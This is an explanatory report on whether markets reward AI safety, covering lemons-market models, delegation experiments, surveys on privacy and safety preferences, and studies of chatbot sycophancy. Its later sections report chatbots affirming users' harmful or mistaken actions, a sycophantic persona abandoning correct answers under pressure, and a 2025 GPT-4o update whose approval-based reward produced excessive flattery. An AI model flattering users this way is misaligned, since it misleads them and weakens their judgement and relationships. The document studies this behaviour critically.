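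The paper is a preprint that no journal has reviewed, and it contains no data on real buyers. Its assumption that people ignore evidence they can't read is probably too pessimistic, since they may rely on a friend or a journalist who can. But the model shows that a market can end up with the worse product even if no company lies. In Akerlof's version, some sellers already have bad products to sell, whereas here both companies could build the better product but decide that it isn't worth the money.

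### Testing the argument on people

Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment to see how people choose between AI systems when some are bad. They recruited 330 people online, and each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a picture of skin showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They learned straight away whether the answer was right, and earned a small bonus for each correct one.

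Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Earlier studies suggested that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

The groups also had different information. Some saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score from outside tests, which was high for all the good systems but also for a third of the bad ones, much as a weak product can do well on a benchmark. A last group also saw the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good systems with certainty. The six groups that saw names or accuracy scores had 50 people each. The fully informed group had 30, and Erlei and colleagues tested it only with nine bad systems.

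The chance of a correct answer from a delegated decision follows from these settings.

| Bad systems out of ten | System chosen at random | System with a high accuracy score | System known to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

The paper's table of expected payoffs doesn't match the settings exactly in some cells, but it leads to the same advice. Someone who is right 55% of the time on his own should always delegate when three systems are bad. With six bad systems, he should delegate only if he can see the accuracy scores, and with nine, only if he has full information.

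Participants delegated less when more of the systems were bad, but they did not cut back nearly enough. In the groups that saw names or accuracy scores, they delegated about 60% of decisions with three bad systems, 48% with six and 33% with nine. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Thirty rounds of immediate feedback barely changed these beliefs.

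Accuracy scores made no clear difference to how often people delegated, but they helped people pick better systems. With three bad systems on the market, participants got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten with scores than with only names. The gain was about 0.8 with six bad systems, and with nine it was about 0.3, which could easily be chance. Even incomplete information was therefore useful as long as there weren't too many bad systems.

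Full information added about three correct answers out of ten in the worst market. Fully informed participants still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. By answering the rest themselves, they missed about five correct answers out of 30 on average. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or a lingering distrust of AI may explain this, but they didn't test any of these explanations, and the group of participants was small.

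Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment tested accuracy, not safety, and suggest that people might underestimate the risk of unsafe systems even with full information. The experiment also made learning unusually easy. A bad system failed 85% of the time and the participant found out at once, whereas a dangerous chatbot may fail once in thousands of conversations without anyone noticing. If people learned so little in the experiment, they will probably learn less about safety.

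In another way, the experiment was harder for buyers than real life. The ten systems changed after every decision, so buyers could not go back to one that had worked or avoid one that had failed. Prices were fixed, and no seller could improve its product or leave. Erlei and colleagues therefore tested how buyers behave in a market for lemons, without the brands and repeat business that might stop a real market from becoming one.

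### How buyers cope anyway

Akerlof thought some markets with hidden quality could survive, and he listed several things that help. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand lets a disappointed customer punish the seller by not coming back. Travellers eat at chain restaurants beside the motorway because they know what to expect, while local people can often find somewhere they prefer. The encyclopedia article *The Market for Lemons* quotes George Hoffer and Michael Pratt, who described the research as divided on whether Akerlof's main example, used vehicles, is a lemons market.

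The risk of losing customers who trust its brand can deter an AI company from selling an unsafe system, if those customers find out about failures soon enough. Suppose customers trust a brand enough to pay $30 a month for the safe assistant and would stay for five years. The company earns $12 a month from each, or $720 in total. If it secretly supplies the unsafe assistant instead, it earns $25 a month until the customer finds out and leaves. Cheating is more profitable if that takes longer than about 29 months. Someone who has three conversations a day with vendor B's chatbot would wait four and a half years on average for a first failure, so he would probably find out too late from his own experience. A news story about another customer's failure might reach him in time. Brands should therefore be a stronger deterrent against failures that make the news than against those that users don't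 recognise.

A well-known company has more to lose from such a story than an unknown one. That may be one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its internal tests, although concern about regulators or the harm itself would explain the decision equally well.

Expert reviewers can run tests that would be impractical for a household. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 conversations with each product, which a consumer magazine could realistically run with some software. If enough customers read the results, a company that charges everyone the same price may find it worthwhile to satisfy them, and the other customers benefit too. But reviewers rely on the same kinds of tests as everyone else, so they are more useful for common failures than for rare ones.

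Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that market prices can keep even mechanics and doctors honest under certain conditions. Customers must be fairly similar, and getting a diagnosis from one expert and the treatment from another must be inefficient. Customers must also be able to verify which treatment they received, or the law must protect them from one that is cheap and inadequate. AI customers are not very similar, since the same answer may be harmless to one and dangerous to another, and subscribers can't inspect the safeguards they are paying for. Some features do make quality easier to check. If a chatbot links its claims to sources, users can follow the links to check them, much as drivers sometimes ask the mechanic to leave the old part in the boot as proof of the repair.

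Large organisations are best placed to tell a safe system from an unsafe one. According to Zhang and colleagues, they often have purchasing rules and audit their vendors, and they can run trials on their own work before signing a contract. They also learn faster after signing. A bank whose chatbot handles a million conversations a month would see about 100 failures with vendor A and 200 with vendor B, provided its staff could recognise them. It could then demand improvements or switch vendors. If the vendor responds by fixing the model itself, households that use the same model also become safer, but they don't benefit if it only adds a filter to the bank's version.

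## Do people pay for the safety they say they want?

A buyer who can recognise the safer of two AI systems may still choose the cheaper one. Economists distinguish between stated preferences (what people say they want) and revealed preferences (what their choices imply when they have to give something up). A shopper may tell a pollster that he cares about hen welfare and then buy the cheapest eggs. He wasn't necessarily lying, because answering the poll didn't require him to give anything up.

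What people buy is usually better evidence of what they value than what they say, but a purchase can show only how much someone values the features they knew about. If buyers can't see that one assistant is safer than another, sales figures are a poor guide to what they would pay for safety. Researchers therefore rely heavily on surveys, and on experiments in which they tell people how the assistants differ in safety.

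### What people ask for

When people describe in their own words what they want from AI, safety is on the list but not at the top. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed short written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI model should always behave. Truthfulness was requested by 49%, friendliness and care by 23%, usefulness by 22% and politeness by 22%. Protection from danger, which included shielding children, discouraging self-harm and refusing to help terrorists, was requested by 21%. Only 2% asked for privacy.

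People who used the same word often meant different things by it. Some defined truth as the consensus of experts, while others wanted to hear unpopular views. People disagreed openly about guardrails, the limits on what a model will discuss or do. Of the 11% who mentioned them, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often because they saw them as censorship. A company that tightened its guardrails would therefore please some customers and annoy others, even if it charged nothing extra. The answers averaged only 40 words, so they mostly show what came to mind first.

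Support for safety can look much stronger when a pollster raises the subject. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. A figure like this doesn't measure what people would give up to get what they want.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment, a method for inferring how much people value a feature from their repeated choices between products with and without it. The 829 participants, from the United States, China, Germany and Australia, each made 11 choices between two AI systems for medical treatment, bank loans or education. Each system came with four of 11 ethical principles, so participants had to trade some principles for others. Privacy, which hardly anyone had raised unprompted in the other study,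 ranked first, followed by fairness and transparency. Avoiding harm ("non-maleficence") ranked fifth. It was about twice as important as average to people choosing a medical system, and much less important to those choosing a system for bank loans.

Most of these preferences were weak. Suppose two systems differed only in that one offered privacy and the other offered solidarity, the lowest-ranked principle. According to the formula that Carroll and colleagues fitted, people would choose privacy about 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they had no preference.

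Preferences varied widely around the average. When Carroll and colleagues grouped participants by their pattern of choices, the largest group (47%) had no clear preference for any principle except responsibility, meaning that someone is answerable for the system. A "safety conscious" group of 8% would choose avoiding harm over solidarity about 89% of the time. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the largest group, which they call "ethically disengaged", may trust regulators to take care of ethics. But people who were confused or answered without much thought would have produced a similar pattern. The experiment also had no prices, so it didn't test whether even the safety conscious group would pay for safety.

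### Turning choices into dollars

Adding a price to a choice experiment lets researchers express a preference in money. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Each was asked six times to choose one of two imaginary subscription plans or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed users' conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

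The method assumes that each plan has a value to the user, which depends on its features and price:

V = (β₁ × human review) + (β₂ × training) + (β₃ × sponsored answers) + (β₄ × price)

Each feature counts as 1 if the plan has it and 0 if it doesn't. The β terms, called coefficients, show how much each feature, or each extra dollar, changes the plan's value. The chance that a user prefers plan A to plan B is

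P(A) = σ(V_A − V_B)

where σ is the same S-shaped curve that described refusals on HarmBench. A computer finds the coefficients that best fit the choices people made. Dividing a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient then gives its value in dollars.

Suppose the coefficient is −0.45 for human review and −0.04 for each dollar of monthly price. Human review then puts users off as much as a price increase of 0.45/0.04 = $11.25 a month. If two plans cost the same and only one had human review, 61% of users would choose the plan without it. If the plan without human review cost $11.25 more, users would divide evenly, and if it cost $20 more, 41% would still choose it. The dollar value is the price difference at which users divide evenly, so some users would pay much more than that to avoid human review and others would pay nothing.

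Zou obtained these values, and also asked people for the main reason behind each choice.

| Feature | Value of avoiding it, per month | Share of choices where it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| Use of conversations in training | $2.97 | 16% |
| Price | – | 38% |

Users valued avoiding human review at $15.24 for tasks they considered highly sensitive, compared with $9.45 for tasks they considered not sensitive. The value they placed on avoiding sponsored answers hardly changed with sensitivity.

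These prices are for privacy and freedom from advertising, which are only part of safety. A customer who pays to keep people from reading his chats could even be buying a product that is slightly more dangerous to others, because AI companies sometimes have staff read suspicious conversations to investigate misuse.

The amounts are probably too high to use as sales forecasts. Nobody had to pay, and Zou left out the choices in which people wanted neither plan, so the values describe only people who would take one of the two. The formula adds the values together, so a plan with all three protections would be worth $20.63 a month more than one with none. Yet only 32% of the ChatGPT users surveyed had any paid plan, including those whose employer or school paid, and only 18% of all users said they had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

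The order of the three features is more trustworthy than the amounts. If people care less about imaginary dollars than real ones, the price coefficient will be too small, and all three values will be too high by the same factor. Doubling the price coefficient, for example, would reduce the value of avoiding human review to $5.60, but that would still be nearly four times the value of avoiding training. Zou, who works for a company called Profound, describes the figures as relative valuations, not market prices.

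### Trust and market share

In the same survey, the most trusted assistant was far from the most popular. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. But among people who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, 66% trusted Claude more than Gemini, and 60% trusted ChatGPT more than Gemini.

The survey doesn't quite show that people choose assistants other than the one they trust most. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% placed it in their top three for trust, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the figures were 54% among people who didn't use it and about 78% among those who did. Each company's own users therefore trusted it about equally. Many people who have never tried Claude have little basis for trusting it, and its position in the rankings doesn't help the company if potential customers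 don't share that opinion.

People may also come to trust what they use, or choose to use what they already trust. Zou acknowledges that a single survey can't separate the two. Trust doesn't measure safety either, since users have few ways to check whether a company deserves it.

### The privacy paradox, and an exception

Researchers call the gap between people's concern about privacy and their behaviour the privacy paradox. More than 80% of Zou's users were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but few had paid for more protection. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive and 47% had used ChatGPT for advice on health or wellness, so at least 29% fell into both groups.

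This paradox predates chatbots. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes field experiments in which many consumers wouldn't pay even a modest amount extra for better privacy. Other studies found that people often demanded a large payment to reveal sensitive facts but would pay comparatively little to protect them. How much people value their privacy therefore depends partly on whether they think they already have it.

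Erlei and colleagues then ran an experiment with real money, in which people seemed to pay too much for protection. In a simulated online store, 610 participants could choose a standard basket worth 20 coins (50 coins were worth a dollar) or one personalised by an AI system, worth 35. To use the AI, they had to share personal data, such as their age, gender and income range. If the data leaked, a seller's pricing algorithm would charge them 30 coins more for a later purchase. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, which made the average loss 9 coins. Others knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%.

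Participants then bid for a label that guaranteed an AI system with no leaks in a second round of shopping. The computer drew a random price between 0 and 30 coins. Anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price, and everyone else paid nothing. Because the bid determined whether a participant bought the label but not its price, her best strategy was to bid exactly what the label was worth to her. Otherwise she could end up paying more than that or missing a chance to buy it for less. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a similar procedure for AI subscriptions, in which participants bid for a week's access to each of four models and may have to pay for one of them.

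No bid above 15 coins made financial sense, because participants could always take the standard basket, which was worth only 15 coins less than the personalised one. When the risk was 30%, someone who would have used the AI anyway and cared only about money should have bid 9 coins. At that risk level, people who had used the AI bid 17.3 coins on average. Across the whole experiment, users of the AI bid 17.7 and non-users 13.6.

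This is an exception to the finding that people won't pay for protection, but the reason is unclear. In a comparison group, no data could leak, and a lottery decided who paid the extra 30 coins. Participants in that group bid about as much to avoid the lottery as others bid to avoid a leak, so participants may have been paying for certainty of any kind rather than for privacy. Some may also have been confused. The highest rational bid was exactly halfway between the lowest and highest bids allowed, so people who guessed near the middle would have come close to it by accident. And 20% of those who paid to remove the financial risk of using the AI then didn't use it.

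Participants showed some sign of a separate concern for privacy. Those who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 or 4 coins on average, while those who had lost the lottery did not.

### Why a perfect guarantee is a special case

The label in the experiment removed all risk and participants had no reason to doubt it, which could be true of few real labels. Erlei and colleagues call their result an upper bound and point out that researchers have found discrepancies between Apple's privacy labels and apps' actual policies.

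A label is worth less to someone who doubts it. Suppose a participant thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the label is wrong and the AI is as likely to leak as any other. The label then prevents an average loss of 6 coins instead of 9. If people also pay extra for certainty, as the experiment suggests, they wouldn't pay that extra for a label they doubt. For rare and dangerous failures, the rule of three means that an honest tester couldn't offer certainty anyway.

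The harm was also unusually easy to understand, because participants knew that a leak would cost them 30 coins within the same session. A real leak might cause no trouble for years, and its victim might never connect it with the company responsible. People tend to give less weight to distant and uncertain harms, so they would probably bid less for protection against real leaks.

### Four reasons for the gap

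People who say they care about safety but don't pay for it may not know that they are at risk or that a safer option exists. They may know about the option but not believe the seller. They may find it too much trouble to change their settings or switch assistants. Or they may not value the protection enough to pay for it. Information would help only those who don't know about the risk or the safer option, better proof would help those who doubt the seller, and safer default settings would help those who find changing too much trouble. None of these would persuade people who don't value the protection enough to pay for it.

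There is good evidence that users are poorly informed. About 60% of the users Zou studied didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Zou also counted how many of five protective tools each person had used, such as temporary chats and deleting the history. People who knew the training policy had used 0.34 more tools than similar people who didn't. Zou concludes that knowledge, not concern, leads people to act.

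The results don't justify such a sharp contrast. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with another 0.17 tools, so the most concerned users had used about 0.67 more tools than the least concerned. That is larger than the difference associated with knowledge. Taking action could also lead to knowledge, since someone who opens the privacy settings to delete her history may learn about the training policy there. A trial that informed a random half of users about the policy could settle whether knowledge leads to action.

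Not knowing the size of a risk can make people more cautious. In the shopping experiment, when people knew that the risk was 30%, a possible leak made no difference to how many used the AI. When they knew only a range for the risk, 34% used it if their age, gender and income range could leak, compared with 56% in the group without leaks. Vague information about a danger may therefore drive customers away from AI products, including safe ones.

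Disbelief is harder to measure. Tran and colleagues asked users to rate from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that their chats would stay private, and the average was 40, on the side of disagreement. Users who doubt every company's promises have little reason to pay for privacy. They may still discuss their health with a chatbot because they need the advice and don't think a more private one exists. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) offers indirect support from a survey about AI services that carry out tasks for people. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee, but trust didn't predict how much. That would make sense if people first decide whether to believe in a service and then consider what it is worth. The shopping experiment used only a perfect guarantee, so it can't show how much doubt matters. A better test would offer the same protection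 with strong proof to some buyers and weak proof to others, and compare their bids.

Zou cites a 2017 experiment by Athey and colleagues in which small obstacles and incentives influenced whether people protected their data more than their stated preferences did. Among AI users, the evidence is mostly indirect. Four of the five protective tools in Zou's count don't require a paid plan, so when someone who wants more privacy doesn't use them, the cause must be ignorance, disbelief or inconvenience rather than price. An AI company could isolate the effect of inconvenience by switching on a protection for a random half of its new users and counting how many in each half had it on later. Zou expects default settings to change behaviour, but didn't test this.

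Choice experiments are the best evidence on how much people value protection, because they remove most of the other obstacles. The researcher tells participants what each plan does, gives them no reason to doubt it, and lets them switch with a click. Zou's users still valued keeping their conversations out of training at only $2.97 a month, so many people who do nothing to prevent it may not mind it much. That explanation is less convincing for human review, which the same users would pay $11.20 a month to avoid. Tran and colleagues' participants also refused to give a chatbot access to their email or devices, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. But that offer was hypothetical too, and people usually demand more to give up their privacy than they will pay to protect it.

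### Severe harm and harm to other people

Privacy is a favourable case for a market, because the buyer bears most of the harm from losing it and can easily imagine that harm. No published study appears to have measured what AI buyers would pay for protection from severe harm, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or from harm to other people. Carroll and colleagues included harm avoidance but not prices. Zou included prices, but only for features concerning privacy and advertising. Erlei and colleagues used real money, but a leak cost participants only 60 cents.

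Two more choice experiments are listed on a public trial register, but neither has posted results. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, planned to have about 5,000 American adults choose between assistants that differ in features such as provider, performance, access and price. Benedetti and Blasco (2026), in *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, designed a similar study of 2,310 students in six European countries, whose plans also differ in accuracy and privacy. Neither study lists severe harm or harm to others among the features, so the results won't show what people would pay to avoid them.

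The closest thing to a measure of what people would pay for AI safety is a calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). It starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. No buyer has offered to pay this, and the calculation doesn't show that anyone would.

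Even someone who would pay $100,000 to remove the whole risk has little selfish reason to pay more for a safer chatbot. If moving one subscription to a more careful company removed a trillionth of the risk, the move would be worth far less than a cent to the subscriber, but about $800 to the world's eight billion people together, with their lives valued at the same rate. A law that covered every company could remove much more of the risk. A person can therefore vote for a compulsory off switch and, without contradiction, refuse to pay an extra dollar a month for an assistant that has one.

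## Do users prefer behaviour that is worse for them?

A company that makes its product safer may find few customers willing to pay extra for it. The problem is harder if the change makes customers like the product less. Flattery, or sycophancy, is the best-studied case. Researchers can change how agreeable a chatbot is, let people talk to it, and measure what they think of it and how it affects them.

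### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 AI models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example reported by The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

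The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points, averaged over three sets of prompts. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed what the writer had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. In a set of 6,560 statements about harmful behaviour, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, the models endorsed 47% of the actions.

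The Reddit result could reflect poor judgement rather than sycophancy, because a model guessing at random between the two available verdicts would also have sided with about half of the writers. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used a test that can distinguish sycophancy from poor judgement. It described 1,591 conflicts from both sides and asked for a verdict on each version. In 25% of the conflicts, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions told each side that it was not at fault, so at least one verdict was wrong unless nobody was to blame.

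### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

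The table gives the effect of the agreeable version compared with the critical one, in points on scales of about seven points.

| Outcome | First experiment (imagined conflict) | Second experiment (imagined conflict) | Third experiment (own conflict, live chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
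| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people who talked to the agreeable chatbot were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. They were also 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. In the imagined conflicts, participants wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

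The second experiment also varied whether participants believed the reply came from an AI or a person. They trusted the supposed AI less and rated its advice lower, but its agreement influenced their view of the conflict just as much as a supposed person's did.

These experiments compared an agreeable chatbot with one that told people they had behaved badly, so some of the extra trust in the agreeable one may reflect how people felt about the critical one. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured intentions, not whether anyone later made peace.

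### Which assistant people choose

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 500 participants to describe a personal problem and discuss it briefly with each of three assistants. One was sycophantic, one was neutral and presented several perspectives, and one challenged the user's views. All three ran on GPT-4o, and participants knew them only as Models A, B and C. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, and the rest divided fairly evenly between the other two.

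People who chose the sycophantic assistant found it easier to talk to than people who chose the challenging assistant found theirs, and were more likely to say that their choice understood them best. But they were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, and less likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. At least some people therefore seem to have chosen the sycophantic assistant for comfort, without believing that its advice was better.

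In a separate survey, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people thought it much more important to get emotional support from friends and family than from AI. But other participants, who discussed a problem with an assistant, got more emotional support from the sycophantic version than from the neutral one. What people say they want from a chatbot may therefore poorly predict what will keep them talking to it.

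People did not tire of the flattery with longer use. In another experiment, which began with 1,400 people, those in the AI groups had 12 conversations with one assistant over three weeks. People with the sycophantic version consistently found it more helpful than people with the neutral version found theirs, and they felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask people close to them.

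They also became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, although it could matter across hundreds of millions of users. The two groups did not differ in emotional well-being or in how much time they spent with other people. Participants were paid to come back, so the experiment can't show whether sycophancy would have kept them as customers.

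### When extra flattery stops working

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the others. In the study, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares, what tax somebody owed, or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone, some after talking to a chatbot with ordinary instructions, and some after talking to one also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. About 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% of the more sycophantic one's.

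Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, although that difference could be due to chance. This last question had a small real consequence, because for 1% of participants, one of their answers decided which chatbot they got at the end.

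The choice of model made roughly three times as much difference. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, and participants did not know which one they were using. They rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful and 0.12 points more enjoyable, and were over 5 percentage points more likely to want to use it again. Extra sycophancy was not the reason they preferred it.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that AI companies have already adjusted their models to agree with users roughly as much as users prefer. To check that their ordinary chatbot was typical, they sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as their more sycophantic version. Models have not clearly become more sycophantic since 2024, although companies could easily have supplied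 much more flattery if users wanted it.

The experiment can't show exactly how much sycophancy users like best, because it didn't include a chatbot that was less sycophantic than usual. Users might have preferred that one to the other two, or they might not care much about sycophancy in this kind of task.

Naveed and Fain did test a less sycophantic version of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed this "objective" version to put accuracy and independent judgement first while remaining respectful. They instructed two other versions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave a fourth no instructions. Without pressure from a user, all four scored 53% to 54% on a test of general knowledge. In another test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The objective version still ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without instructions and 9% for the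 strongly sycophantic one.

In the first experiment, 200 people each discussed political topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of these versions. Despite the objective version's reliability, they rated it lower than the one without instructions, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust on five-point scales. Neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the one without instructions. In a second experiment, 198 people revised two emails with the AI's feedback, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they had used.

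Naveed and Fain point out that these ratings do not show that people prefer wrong answers. They measured accuracy in separate tests, so participants never saw the sycophantic versions abandon a correct answer. The objective version may also have been rated lower for its tone rather than its disagreement. With about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small difference between the sycophantic versions and the ordinary one.

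### How the studies fit together

Most of the apparent contradiction disappears once we look at what each study compared.

| Study | Subject | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Which users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Own or imagined conflicts | Told to condemn the user's actions | About as agreeable as products on the market | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal advice | Neutral or challenging | Told to agree and support | More agreeable |
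| Naveed and Fain | Political opinions | Told to put accuracy first | No special instructions | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Political opinions | No special instructions | Told to be sycophantic | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly economic decisions | Ordinary instructions | Told to build the user's confidence | Less agreeable, slightly |

Users seem to dislike chatbots that are much less agreeable than today's products, but more agreeable ones seem to please them little more, if at all. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's view that companies are already close to the level of agreeableness that users like best. It also fits the argument of Cheng and colleagues that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy. The market may not be making models more sycophantic, but a company that made its model much less sycophantic could still lose users' approval.

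The level of sycophancy users like best may depend on the task. Someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number, while someone who has quarrelled with his sister may mainly want sympathy. No study has tested the full range of sycophancy on both kinds of task, so this explanation is tentative. The preference for agreement extends beyond personal problems, since Naveed and Fain's participants also rated the objective version lower when they discussed politics.

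Whether a sycophantic chatbot appears harmful also depends on what it is compared with. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic but still improved decisions, apparently because its useful information outweighed its bias. On tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to it than they did alone. It also drew people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's choices typically differ). Of 249 researchers who forecast the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

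In a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than one with a neutral assistant did. Some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic, rather than the agreeable one making them less so. Cheng and Lee worked on both papers, so rival teams with opposing views are unlikely to explain the difference.

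### From ratings to training and release

User approval matters because companies use it to train their chatbots. A developer can ask people which of two answers they prefer, or record users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It can then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

This process can exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The reward model will learn to score agreement slightly higher. Training then favours whichever answer scores higher, so the chatbot may learn to agree nearly every time, unless another part of its training counteracts this.

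OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained of excessive flattery. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

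A simplified example shows how a new reward can have this effect. Suppose the total score for an answer is

score = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user approval

where w is the weight on approval. A candid answer gets 0.6 from the main reward and 0.3 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.7. With no weight on approval, the candid answer wins by 0.60 to 0.50. With a weight of 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 0.56 to 0.51. The change happens when the weight passes 0.2, so a modest adjustment can reverse which kind of answer the model learns to give.

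OpenAI's usual tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Researchers had been publishing such tests since at least 2023. The company released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

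The withdrawal shows that users will object to flattery when it is obvious enough. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users objected to losing the older model, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. The users who objected were not asking for the April update, which had lasted only a few days. Some missed GPT-4o's warmth, while others had grown used to how it worked. We can't tell from public complaints how many users felt either way. In Conlon and Schwardmann's blind comparison, people preferred the newer GPT-5.2.

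In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied posts and comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit between July and December 2025. Many users found constant praise irritating, and some worried that it encouraged delusions or dependence. But users who were isolated or dealing with trauma or mental illness often sought affirming answers for emotional support. That support may benefit someone who has nobody else to talk to, even if it comes with a risk. Noshin and colleagues therefore argue against removing sycophancy altogether.

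### Can users see the harm?

People may choose a sycophantic chatbot because they don't value safety much, or because they can't see the harm at the time. The experiments largely rule out price and inconvenience as explanations, because every version was free and equally easy to use.

There is good evidence that much of the harm is hidden from users. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants described the critical one that way. In the three-week study, the loss of social satisfaction showed up only as a difference between two groups' averages. A user who felt slightly less satisfied with his friends could not tell that his chatbot was responsible. Sycophantic advice can therefore be a credence good, like other bad advice.

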